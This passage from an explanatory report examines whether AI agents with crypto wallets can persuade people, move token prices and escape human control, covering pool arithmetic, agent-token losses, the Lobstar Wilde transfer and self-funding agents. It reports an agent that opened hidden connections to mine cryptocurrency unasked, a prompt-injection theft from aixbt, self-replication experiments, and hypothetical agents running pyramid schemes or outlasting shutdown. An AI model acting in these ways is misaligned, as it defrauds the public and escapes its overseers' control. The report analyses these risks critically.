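| Continuous testing | The Patriot Bait operator tracked his audience's engagement | Trend Micro describes no system that improved its own messages |
| Persistence | The Patriot Bait channel ran for five years | AI wrote for it only near the end |

None of these cases combines all five. There may be more swarms than have been found, because a good one could go unnoticed, as fox8 might have without its operator's mistake. But the possibility of undetected swarms isn't evidence that they work. If swarms were already changing many people's behaviour, some of the change should show up in votes, sales or prices, even if nobody could identify the accounts behind it.

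Continuous testing may be easier in crypto than in politics. Schroeder and colleagues note that a swarm needs measurable feedback to improve. A political campaign learns how people voted only once every few years, and only in total. An agent that sells a token can see purchases on the blockchain within seconds of a post, although the post may not have caused them.

### Whether reach or skill is the limit

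More persuasive models could make automated accounts effective if most of them now fail because their posts are crude, but will change little if most fail because few people see them.

Most of the evidence from real platforms suggests that reach limits what automated accounts can do. fox8's operator ran 1,140 accounts but had a smaller outside audience than many individual influencers. The man behind Patriot Bait automated nearly everything, but he had spent years gathering his subscribers. Better writing also doesn't give people more time to read. When every promoter can produce unlimited posts, the posts compete for the same reading time, and most of the extra ones go unread. If people come to suspect that any stranger may be a bot, as Gilbert feared, they may also pay less attention to the posts they do see.

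The Reddit accounts are the best field evidence that AI can be skilled at persuasion. The forum's readers were attentive, and the AI was considerably more persuasive with them than ordinary commenters were, but it changed 137 minds in four months. The Russian campaign had 32 million potential readers and produced no detectable change in opinion. No published case has combined an audience that large with a success rate as high as the Reddit accounts had.

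Skill can also create reach, which makes the two harder to separate. In 2016, most people who received posts from foreign influence accounts did not follow those accounts. The posts reached them through ordinary users' retweets, which made up 75% to 80% of the exposure by election day. Among the Russian accounts, 1% produced 89% of the group's content in people's feeds. A model that wrote more shareable posts could therefore gain readers without starting with any. Writing such posts is a different skill from changing someone's mind in a ten-minute conversation, and the persuasion experiments did not measure it. Truth Terminal's jokes were shareable, though a famous investor helped them spread.

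An operator can also take over an audience that someone else built. Cresci and colleagues recall that in 2013 hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to post a false report that an attack had injured President Obama. US stocks lost $136 billion almost at once. The hackers didn't need to write a skillful post, because readers already trusted the account and trading programs already relied on it.

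The reach an operator needs depends on the goal. An audience of 17,000 is far too small to swing a national election. But if 1% of those people each spent $50 on a token, the total would be $8,500, a good return for one person with almost no costs. The second premise is therefore much easier to defend for small token markets than for public opinion. In either case, an operator starting from nothing would currently gain more from a ready-made audience than from a more persuasive model.

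## How posts turn into token prices, and who gained and lost

The risk argument's third premise is that agents or their operators can turn attention into money. A follower who donates pays the agent directly. A follower who buys a token usually pays a liquidity pool, and the agent gets some of that money only if it later sells its own tokens or receives a share of trading fees. How much it can make depends on how the pool calculates prices and on who else is selling.

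### The arithmetic of a pool

Uniswap, one of the most widely used trading systems on blockchains, sets prices with a formula that many other systems have copied. Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, explain it before turning to the scams they studied. If a pool holds x tokens and y dollars, every trade has to leave their product the same:

x × y = k

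The price per token for a very small purchase is y divided by x. When someone buys, dollars go in and tokens come out, so the price rises.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, which makes the price $0.10. An AI agent holds another 500,000 tokens. Its posts lead followers to spend $100,000, and then it sells everything. Ignoring fees, the pool changes as follows:

| Stage | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price |
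|---|---|---|---|
| Before the posts | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| After followers spend $100,000 | 500,000 | $200,000 | $0.40 |
| After the agent sells 500,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| After the followers sell their 500,000 | 1,500,000 | $66,667 | $0.04 |

The agent receives $100,000. If it had sold before posting, it would have received only $33,333, so the posts earned it an extra $66,667. The followers paid $100,000 and can now sell their tokens for only $33,333, so they lost $66,667. The two amounts match because the agent's extra money came entirely from the followers.

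The example also shows why market capitalisation overstates what holders can withdraw. At a price of $0.40, the 1,500,000 tokens in existence have a market capitalisation of $600,000, up from $150,000 before the posts, although only $100,000 has come in since. The followers paid that $100,000 for tokens now worth $200,000 at the latest price, and the agent's tokens are worth another $200,000. But if the agent and the followers all sold, they would receive $133,333 between them, a third of the combined $400,000.

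The followers' loss depends on how many tokens the agent holds. If it held none, the followers could all sell and get their $100,000 back. If it held 100,000 and sold first, they would lose $24,242. Buyers who know how much the agent holds can therefore estimate their risk and treat its posts as a seller's advertising. Otherwise, they see a price that has quadrupled and no sign that anyone is about to sell.

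Followers who buy and sell quickly can gain more from an agent's posts than the agent does. Suppose half of the $100,000 arrives first and buys 333,333 tokens, and the other half buys the remaining 166,667 at twice the average price. If the early buyers sell before the agent, they receive $80,000, a profit of $30,000. The agent then gets $45,000, only $11,667 more than it would have received without the posts. The late buyers recover $8,333 of their $50,000.

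The effect on price also depends on the size of the pool. Spending d dollars in a pool that holds y dollars multiplies the price by (1 + d/y)², which is a factor of four in the example. The same $100,000 would raise the price by about 2% in a pool holding $10 million, so a modest audience can move the price of an obscure token but barely affect that of a large one.

### The boom and fall in agent tokens

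Agent tokens rose and fell within about a year. Their combined market capitalisation grew from almost nothing to as much as $15.7 billion in several months, according to figures in Sherwood News' *“AI agent” crypto tokens rise as traders look to ride the AI wave*. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites $8.6 billion for December 2024. These totals depend heavily on which projects count as agents.

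Yu and colleagues found that the tokens in their sample fell 93% on average from their highest prices, with a range of 88% to 99%. By comparison, SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period. The largest token in the sample, ai16z, reached a market capitalisation of $2.7 billion on January 9, 2025.

Very large losses after a boom, such as a 93% fall, are normal even for crypto tokens with no agent behind them. Blockworks Research's *One in Twenty-Four* examined 187 tokens that had outperformed Bitcoin in the boom of 2020 and 2021. Their median loss from November 2021 to June 2026 was 97.6%. Agent tokens fell much faster, mostly by the middle of 2025.

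Prices also had little to do with what the agents owned. ai16z's peak market capitalisation was about 118 times the peak value of its treasury. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a peak market capitalisation of $22.7 million and a treasury that never exceeded $2,244, a ratio of about 10,000. On a similar measure, established crypto protocols have ratios below 1. Owning an agent's token doesn't necessarily give the holder a claim on its treasury, so a high ratio isn't a mistake in itself, but it does mean that buyers were paying for something other than the assets, most likely because they hoped to resell the token for more.

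### What 925,323 wallets gained and lost

Yu and colleagues began with 1,900 crypto projects that data companies had labelled as AI. They picked 11 on Solana whose treasuries they could trace, including Truth Terminal, and calculated the gains and losses of the 925,323 wallets that had held those 11 projects' tokens. They left out agents on Virtuals because buyers there must first acquire Virtuals' own currency, which makes it hard to tell who is investing in which agent.

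The researchers inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, treating an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale. They matched each sale with the wallet's oldest remaining tokens, then added the unrealized gain or loss on whatever was left. Suppose a wallet gains 100 tokens when the price is $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. It makes $100 on the first 100 tokens and loses $50 on the next 50. If the price later falls to $0.20, the last 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $10, leaving the wallet with a total loss of $90.

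By the end of February 2026, the wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million. About 62% had lost money, 28% had gained, and the rest had broken even. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of the gains. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. Most of the money seems to have moved from some holders to others, as in the pool example, although both totals include paper gains and losses.

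| Project | Wallets | Average result | Median result | Share that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | 6.2% |

Most of the combined $191.7 million loss comes from one small project, Aiccelerate DAO. Multiplying its average loss by its number of wallets gives about $166 million, or 87% of the total, from 1% of the wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. Wallets in the other ten projects lost about $26 million in total, an average of $28 per wallet. The combined loss is therefore a poor measure of what a typical holder lost, which was a few dollars or almost nothing.

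Truth Terminal's holders had the largest combined gain, at $24.1 million. But the median wallet lost a cent and 53.8% of wallets lost money, so a minority of wallets produced the overall gain. The largest gain by a single wallet was $7 million, and the largest loss was $96.8 million. The wallet with that loss may belong to an exchange, since exchanges keep many customers' coins in one wallet and Yu and colleagues do not describe removing exchange wallets. If it does, many ordinary buyers appear in the data as a single holder.

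People can also spread their holdings over several wallets. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in about a quarter of 6,000 memecoins, wallets other than the creator's bought the coin in the same block in which it appeared. A stranger could not react that fast, which suggests that the creator was buying through other wallets. If this was also common among agent tokens, most of the gains went to even fewer people than the wallet figures suggest.

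### What the treasuries gained

The 11 treasuries were up by a combined $34.3 million. They mostly held other tokens, many of them small and hard to sell, so this gain was not simply money transferred from the holders who lost. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury gained while its holders lost heavily, but Truth Terminal's treasury lost while its holders gained overall.

Truth Terminal's loss may be an artifact of the method, which counts gifts as purchases at the market price. Strangers gave the bot most of its tokens. If someone gives a wallet tokens worth $1 million and their price then falls by 90%, the method records a $900,000 loss, even though the owner paid nothing. The method also understates insiders' profits, because it treats a founder's free tokens as if the founder had bought them at the market price.

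Public wallets also don't show whether a program or a person made a treasury's trades, and ElizaOS's developers told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The $34.3 million is therefore weak evidence that agents were good investors. It also doesn't measure what their operators earned, because an operator who sold tokens from a personal wallet would appear anonymously among the 925,323 holders.

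Early holders made a great deal of money, and the largest single profit, in ai16z, was $158.2 million. Yu and colleagues think insiders and large investors probably took much of the money, but they did not identify the owners of the winning wallets, which is the main gap in the evidence for the third premise. Some owners may have been operators, and others strangers who bought early.

The paper also reports the holders' peak combined gain inconsistently, as $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. It states that the median result was negative for every project, but its results put two of the medians at $0.00. Two of its three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their figures are unflattering to agent tokens, though they attribute the losses to an immature market and not to a flaw in the platforms.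 The data cover only one boom and its aftermath, so later agents could turn out differently.

### Ordinary memecoins and pump-and-dumps

Many tokens with no AI agent behind them have made a few early holders rich and left most buyers with losses. *Early Wallet Behavior and Transparency in Meme Coin Markets* (Baran, Kéri and Koturić, 2025) found that a small group of early or well-placed wallets took most of the profits from TRUMP, MELANIA and LIBRA, three memecoins that politicians or their families had promoted.

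Cernera and colleagues studied a more openly predatory market by collecting 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels advertised as pump-and-dumps between May 2021 and January 2025. They tested whether buyers could resell each token, using a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time. In 71.5% of the operations, buyers could not sell or could recover very little. These tokens, called honeypots, have smart contracts that let only the creator and a few chosen addresses trade normally.

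The creator of one such token, VAULT, first made 30 small trades to make it look active. After a channel announced it, 33 addresses spent about $1,589 and received no tokens. The pool formula doesn't protect buyers here, because the contract determines whether they get anything to sell back. A honeypot's creator also takes far less risk than the agent in the pool example, because nobody else can sell first.

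| Group | Share that gained | Share that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of the 11 agent tokens | 28.0% | 62.2% |
| Early buyers in real pump-and-dumps | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Late buyers in real pump-and-dumps | 13.4% | 86.6% |
| Outside buyers of honeypots | 13.7% | 86.3% |

Holders of agent tokens did better than people who joined a pump-and-dump after the announcement. The comparison is rough, because the agent figures include early holders and cover many months, while the pump-and-dump figures cover trading around each announcement. The agent projects in the sample were also unusually successful and had traceable treasuries, so someone who bought a random agent token may well have done worse.

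Ordinary memecoins also show that a rising price is poor evidence of successful persuasion. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) collected 34,988 memecoins in October 2024 and tracked their prices for three months, about the time agent tokens were booming. Of these, 707 more than doubled in price, and the published version of the study reports signs of artificial growth in almost 83% of those.

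These signs included wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a token look popular, and small purchases that sharply raised the price. The second tactic works because of the pool formula. If a pool holds only $1,000, anyone can quadruple the token's price by spending another $1,000. The signs don't prove that manipulation caused each rise, but someone who saw an agent praise one of these tokens just before its price doubled could easily credit the post for a rise caused by wash trading.

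### Whether the agents' words moved prices

Some developers do credit their agents' posts with raising token prices. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper about the agent Zerebro, attributes the early $13 million market capitalisation of Zerebro's token mainly to the memes the agent posted on Twitter, Telegram and Warpcast. The explanation is plausible, but Zerebro launched during a boom, and nobody knows what the token would have been worth without the memes.

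The timing of the boom suggests that individual agents' posts mattered less than the general mood. Six of the ten tokens for which Yu and colleagues give dates peaked in market capitalisation between January 2 and 14, 2025. Their agents did different things and wrote different posts, so the peaks would probably have been further apart if each token's price had depended mainly on how persuasive its own agent was. Posts from a few famous agents may still have helped create the mood that lifted all the tokens.

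Token prices also influence posts. The traders who coaxed Truth Terminal into endorsing GOAT had already bought the coin, so the endorsement could not have caused their purchases, though it probably attracted later buyers. Exchanges also moved the market. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* reports that in October 2024 the exchange Binance began offering bets on GOAT's price with up to 75 times leverage.

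An AI account can attract people to crypto in other ways. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) examines Farcaster, a social network whose users can link wallets to their accounts. An AI program there called Clanker creates a memecoin, with its own pool, for anyone who posts a name and a description. When Grok, the AI account on X, launched a token called DRB through Clanker in March 2025, wallet linking on Farcaster rose by 37%. People may have been responding to the novelty of one AI program ordering a token from another, which would wear off with repetition. The figure counts linked wallets, not purchases, so it can't show whether anyone made money.

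Most promotional text probably has no measurable effect on prices. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a collection of posts from the social network for AI agents, contains 50,926 posts whose text shows signs of pump-and-dump promotion, but these signs don't show whether anyone bought the tokens.

In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity*, Moura, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) checked more than 20 million messages from public Telegram channels, posted between July 2021 and July 2022, against prices. They found 9,799 cases in which mentions of a particular coin surged on a given day. For each case, they compared the market in the 90 minutes before and after the coin's first mention that day, using Bitcoin and stablecoins to remove movements that affected the whole market.

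Only 302 of the surges coincided with an immediate jump, and 120 of those, or about 1.2% of all the surges, passed the remaining checks. Moura and colleagues classed 47 as likely pump-and-dumps, because the price soon lost most of its gain or trading dried up, and 73 as more lasting rises. They regard even these as correlations, not proof that the messages moved the price. The method could also miss real effects, since the first mention of the day may come hours before the message that people act on. Still, the low rate suggests that famous successes are a poor guide to how often promotion works.

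Fake comments are the closest large-scale parallel to an agent's posts. Luo and colleagues used a language model to identify automated hype, such as "Bro moon incoming right now", in the comments on their 6,000 memecoins. Coins with such comments tended to reach higher prices and to keep their liquidity for longer after the peak. But a coin that does well stays visible for longer, which gives bots more time to comment, so success may lead to the comments. In *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, Ding, Luo and Xu (2025) tried to separate the tactics used on the same coins, and found that creators and very fast traders profited by secretly buying early at low prices. Hype can help them sell, but their profit also depends on having bought before anyone else.

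### aixbt as a market commentator

The agent aixbt is the best suited to testing whether posts move prices. It mentions so many of other people's tokens that researchers can compare a large number of posts instead of relying on one spectacular case like GOAT. It gathers information from social media and markets and posts on X about coins that look promising. It runs on Virtuals and has its own token, AIXBT, which had 421,080 holders in November 2025. Its treasury held just $3,393 at the time, after a theft earlier that year.

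People who followed aixbt closely thought it moved prices. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, concluded after nearly a month that the surges following its posts were real, especially for AI tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million. This fits the pool arithmetic, since the same purchases raise the price of a small token much more.

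CryptoRank described a trader who briefly tested 117 of aixbt's picks and reported an average return of 24%, in a week when the wider market was weak. BeInCrypto, a crypto news site, reported that 48% of the tokens rose after aixbt mentioned them and that the average return was 19%. It isn't clear whether that average covers every token or only those that rose. If it covers only those that rose, and the other 52% fell by 20% on average, someone who bought them all would have lost about 1%.

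None of these figures shows what would have happened without the posts. aixbt looks for tokens that people are already discussing, which may keep rising whether or not it mentions them. A program that spotted trends accurately but influenced nobody could produce the same average return as one whose followers bought everything it named.

Short-term gains can also turn into losses. The Kelley School of Business reported that someone who bought a small token on the day a human influencer tweeted about it and held it for 30 days would lose 7.9%. A follower could profit only by selling soon after the tweet, which is often impractical. Luo and colleagues proved that on Pump.fun, where each purchase raises the price, anyone who copies another trader's purchases always pays more than that trader did. In their tests, the traders their system selected earned 14% per coin on average, and people copying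 them would have earned 3%. Followers who buy after an aixbt post have the same disadvantage against anyone who bought before it.

A Blockchain Research Lab working paper, as summarised by BeInCrypto, comes closer to isolating the effect of one person's posts. It compares cryptocurrency returns after six of Elon Musk's posts with the returns normally expected. After a one-word post about Dogecoin, the coin's price rose 8% more than expected in five minutes and 17% more in an hour. An existing trend is a poor explanation for a jump within minutes of a post that contained no news.

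No published study seems to have done this for an AI agent. The before-and-after comparison of prices described for GOAT would also work for aixbt's posts, but aixbt's operator could run a better test. The program could pick two equally promising tokens, mention one of them, chosen at random, and compare their prices over the next hour and the next month. The average difference over many pairs would measure the posts' effect on price. The test would also move real markets, and some people who bought the mentioned tokens would probably lose money.

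## What a wallet adds to an agent that can persuade

The money that an AI agent's posts bring in matters more if the agent can use it to gain influence or to keep running when someone wants to switch it off. The risk argument's fourth premise is that the agent can use money in these ways. Marino and Juels make the fullest case for this premise. In the 2025 version of their paper, they warned of "formidable new vectors of AI harm". In the 2026 revision, they call these routes to harm "categorically new" and maintain that they do not arise when an agent has access only to ordinary money.

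### From four properties to a pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains. In general, nobody can order the network to halt a payment or close an account (they call this sovereignty). Recorded payments and most smart contracts are permanent (immutability), and addresses carry no names (pseudonymity). Finally, because a smart contract pays automatically, two parties can do business without trusting each other.

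AI agents add their own problems because they work at a speed and scale that people cannot match, make mistakes, and sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

In one case they imagine, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. A pyramid scheme pays earlier members with later members' money. Suppose each member pays $100 to whoever recruited them and then recruits three more people. When recruitment stops, the newest members, about two-thirds of the total, have each paid $100 and received nothing.

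Marino and Juels use this case to illustrate three routes to harm:

- **Autonomy.** Nobody can remove the contract from the blockchain. If the agent is still running, it can keep collecting the proceeds and spend them on something worse. If someone has shut it down, the contract can go on taking people's money.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to connect the contract to the agent that wrote it, so they don't know which program to stop. They also can't tell how many similar schemes come from agents, which makes it hard to decide how much effort to put into prevention.
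- **Automaticity.** The agent can find helpers more easily, because a contract guarantees their payment. In the scenario, it bets its proceeds on a violent crime and posts a reward for committing it. Whoever accepts need not know that an AI is paying, and the offer can outlast the agent.

The pyramid scheme depends on persuasion more than the paper acknowledges. A contract can't recruit anyone, and without new members it earns nothing. The promotion happens on social platforms, which can suspend accounts, so promotion, the scheme's most important part, may also be the easiest to stop. Even after a suspension, existing members would still have a reason to recruit, as GOAT's holders did.

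A smart contract that offers a reward for a crime has a different weakness. It cannot observe the world, so it needs an outside service, called an oracle, to report whether the crime took place. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, suggest that a language model could fill this role by reading news reports. The contract would then depend on the company running the model, which could refuse. Allen and colleagues recommend showing the model the whole contract, because a question about one detail in a news story can look innocent. A criminal could set up an oracle that never refuses, but both sides would have to be convinced that its reports were honest. The paper presents all this as a future risk.

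### Where people can still step in

Blockchains are easier to police through the companies that connect them to ordinary money. Exchanges, where people swap crypto for ordinary money, often have to identify their customers and can turn some away. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, have both frozen tokens. Agents mostly pay in Circle's USDC, so Circle's ability to freeze it considerably weakens the claim of sovereignty.

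Marino and Juels reply that users can get around these controls. Some exchanges barely check identities, and services called mixers combine many people's coins to obscure who paid whom. As more sellers accept stablecoins directly, an agent may also need exchanges less. Stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them.

Most blockchains are public, so anyone can follow the money from address to address, and investigators can often identify someone who cashes out. Marino and Juels accept this objection to their claim about anonymity, but a transaction record still doesn't show whether a program or a person initiated the transaction.

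An agent that relies on persuasion also has more trouble staying anonymous, because to raise money it has to tell people where to send it. Followers who know the address can watch it, and so can a stablecoin issuer. The agent could move the funds through a mixer, but its social media account would remain easy to find. The danger Marino and Juels describe therefore fits an agent that quietly trades or steals better than one that asks the public for support.

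Irreversibility has exceptions too. Ethereum's users once rolled back its ledger, and some contracts include an emergency exit, but neither is much help to someone who has sent money to the wrong address. Marino and Juels concede that each of these gaps would make the harms milder, and they base several of their proposed defences on the gaps.

A critic could also say that these are old blockchain crimes with a new culprit. People were running fraudulent investment schemes on Ethereum well before language models could, and the paper cites a 2019 study of them. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate on a larger scale, make errors, adopt intermediate goals and develop dangerous abilities. Most of these are reasons to expect more harm rather than a new kind of harm, so they support the word "formidable" better than the word "new". The best candidate for a new harm is fraud that no human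 intended, since the threat of prison would deter nobody. But even in their scenario, an operator deployed the agent with a careless instruction.

### Unstoppable agents and ordinary servers

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research consortium, published the survey by Allen and colleagues in June 2026 and updated it in August. Juels co-edited it, so it isn't independent support for his earlier paper. Two of the survey's claims seem to conflict. Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets and social media accounts. But they also list the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the industry's misconceptions.

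They resolve part of the conflict by separating two meanings of "autonomy". A program has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has "execution autonomy" if people cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. Modern agents have a good deal of the first and usually little of the second, because whoever runs the server can switch them off. A wallet provides automation, meaning that the agent can pay without a person approving each payment, but it provides neither kind of autonomy. Ordinary financial services can offer the same automation.

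Suppose an agent holds $1 million and runs on one company's server. If the company switches off the server, the money stays at its address with no program left to spend it. If copies of the agent instead run on machines that many strangers rent out by the hour, switching off one machine doesn't stop the agent, but it needs the money in its wallet to rent a replacement. An unstoppable agent therefore needs both money and somewhere to run, so both of the survey's claims can be true.

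How soon this could happen depends on whether an agent can copy itself to new machines. The survey cites one experiment in which models made working copies of themselves on the computer they were already using. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not all of them, and struggled particularly with identity checks. That test predates the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But an identity check is partly a rule that a hosting company chooses to enforce, and a more capable model doesn't remove that rule.

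### Lobstar Wilde's $441,788 mistake

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up a persuasive agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. He gave it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, which it could spend freely. According to ForkLog, a crypto news site, he did this on February 20, 2026, and told the agent to turn the money into $1 million. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash doesn't mention that target and recalls telling the agent to be itself and have fun.

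The agent had thousands of followers within hours. Strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, arranged for the agent's wallet to receive fees from each trade, and gave it 5% of the supply. People begged the agent for money, and it made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending the tokens to one of them, and posting a mocking reply. The posts entertained its followers and encouraged trading, which brought in more fees.

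On February 22 a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, everything it had. Marino and Juels describe the intended gift as a $100 tip, but Pash puts it at around $300.

Reports of the tokens' value range from $250,000 to $450,000. The best-documented figure is $441,788, which the crypto news site HodlFM gives for a transaction at 4:32 pm UTC. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, rounds this to $441,000, and Pash rounds up to $450,000. The lowest figure matches the one in the agent's own post.

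All of these are paper values. The recipient sold at once, which drove the price down, and got a little over $40,000, about 9% of $441,788. LOBSTAR's market capitalisation fell to about $600,000, then rebounded to more than $8 million. Marino and Juels report that the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, but they must mean LOBSTAR, because SOL's market is far too large for one such transfer to move its price that much.

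According to Pash, the agent lost track of its balance after its session crashed earlier that day and he had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and recovered its habit of paying beggars, but not the knowledge that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase. Some observers instead blamed a misplaced decimal point, and ChainCatcher reports that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation is more convincing, because a decimal error would have matched the exact number of tokens in the wallet only by a remarkable coincidence.

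The blunder made the agent richer. Its post about the mistake had 600,000 views, and the people mocking it also traded the token, which generated fees. By the end of the day the agent had 17,000 followers and more than $300,000 in its wallet. If the fee were 1% of each trade, earning $250,000 would take $25 million of trading. An agent paid this way only has to keep people trading, without selling its own tokens or persuading anyone that they are a good investment.

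Giving money away probably brought the agent more attention than its posts alone would have, which supports the first half of the fourth premise. The support is limited because most of the details come from Pash, and outsiders can't check how much he guided the agent.

The case is evidence against the claim that money makes an agent harder to stop. The agent crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Despite its full wallet, it did nothing for more than six hours, until Pash noticed and restarted it.

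A wallet also gives people a reason to manipulate the agent. Treasure David's absurd story earned him $40,000, though only because the agent made a mistake. According to Marino and Juels, an attacker stole about $100,000 in ether from aixbt, the market commentator, by using injected commands to make it send the funds.

### Agents that hire people

After the mistake, Lobstar Wilde began paying strangers $500 each to run errands. A man in Washington sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone. A woman in Málaga asked a stranger on a beach what she was waiting for. A man in Utah climbed a snowy peak and wrote a letter about what he imagined was on the other side. Pash reports that the agent rejected three people who faked their evidence with AI-generated images and Google search results.

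RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, tried to turn such errands into a business. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani developed it, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search these profiles and book someone directly, or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for applications.

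Workers signed up on RentAHuman much faster than jobs appeared. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gave early figures. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted the public listings on February 20, and YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected those that turned up in searches on May 31. The latest figure comes from RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

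| Date in 2026 | Workers the site claimed | Signs of demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | over 81,000 | about 80 active agents | The News International |
| February 20 | 539,000 | 303 active listings | *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* |
| May 31 | not given | 980 listings | YeckehZaare |
| December | over 787,000 | not given | RentAHuman |

In February there were nearly 1,800 registered workers for every active listing, though some listings wanted several people. The home page then advertised 12,049 "total bounties", but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* concludes that this number probably counted every opening in every task the site had ever listed. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reported that some listed tasks were not completed despite attracting several applicants.

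Many of the customers may be people. The site records whether a request came from a connected agent, other software or a person using the web page. heise online's *Rent a human* found that humans wrote some of the requests, and suggested that the sillier ones were meant to feed the hype about agents. Even a request from an agent's account may have been written to an operator's detailed instructions. By December the site was inviting anyone to post a task, and its suggestions included putting a sign on a busy street corner.

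Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried the work by offering himself for hire at $5 an hour. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, so he applied for tasks himself. One offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but he never heard back. Another, from an agent called Adi, offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email. He then agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but they weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for an AI start-up.

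RentAHuman also differs from the marketplace Marino and Juels fear, in which a smart contract guarantees payment and no middleman can interfere. RentAHuman is a middleman. It says payments are held in escrow until the work is done, and as the company running the website, it can remove listings. It is less clear who employs the worker. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent has no legal identity, so the employer might be the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the platform.

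### Agents meant to pay their own way

An agent that could buy its own computing would not need an operator to pay its bills. In February 2026, a developer who uses the name Sigil announced such an agent, called the Automaton. His project, Conway Research, says it can earn money, improve itself and copy itself. *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critical analysis from COAI Research, quotes the Automaton's governing rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

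The rule comes down to simple arithmetic. If an agent has W dollars, spends c a day and earns r a day, then as long as c is greater than r it can run for

T = W / (c − r)

days. With $50,000, costs of $100 a day and no income, it lasts 500 days. With an income of $60 a day it lasts 1,250, and once it earns $100 it can continue indefinitely. Gifts count as much as wages here, so a popular beggar could outlast a useful worker.

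The formula assumes that someone will sell the agent computing. Conway's marketplace, Conway Cloud, is supposed to rent out servers and access to models for stablecoins, without requiring an account or proof of identity. If it works, it removes the obstacle that gave models particular trouble in the replication experiment. Bankless, a crypto publication, noted at the time that nobody had verified whether it worked at any meaningful scale. The announcement is evidence of what Sigil wants to build, but it doesn't show that an agent has covered its costs.

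Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected publicly on February 19. ForkLog reports that he thinks it is harmful to lengthen the "feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning to let programs run longer without people reacting to what they do. He argued that, for now, this produces worthless content instead of solving people's problems.

The market for agent tokens is a poor measure of usefulness. Lobstar Wilde's income rose when it gave away tokens by mistake, and many people bought GOAT because they expected to resell it. An agent could survive on such income without helping its customers, which weakens the argument that customers provide feedback by paying and that an agent nobody wants will run out of money.

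CryptoRank reports that Buterin also criticised the project for presenting itself as decentralised while relying on large technology companies' servers. If it does rely on them, the Automaton is less independent than advertised, and also less dangerous, because those companies can switch it off.

### Whether payment replaces persuasion

An agent that needs one person to do one thing can pay them instead of persuading them. Someone paid $20 to photograph a shop window doesn't have to believe anything about the agent or its goals. Persuasion is cheaper when the agent needs many people, because hiring a thousand workers costs about a thousand times as much as hiring one, while a post costs nearly the same to publish however many people read it.

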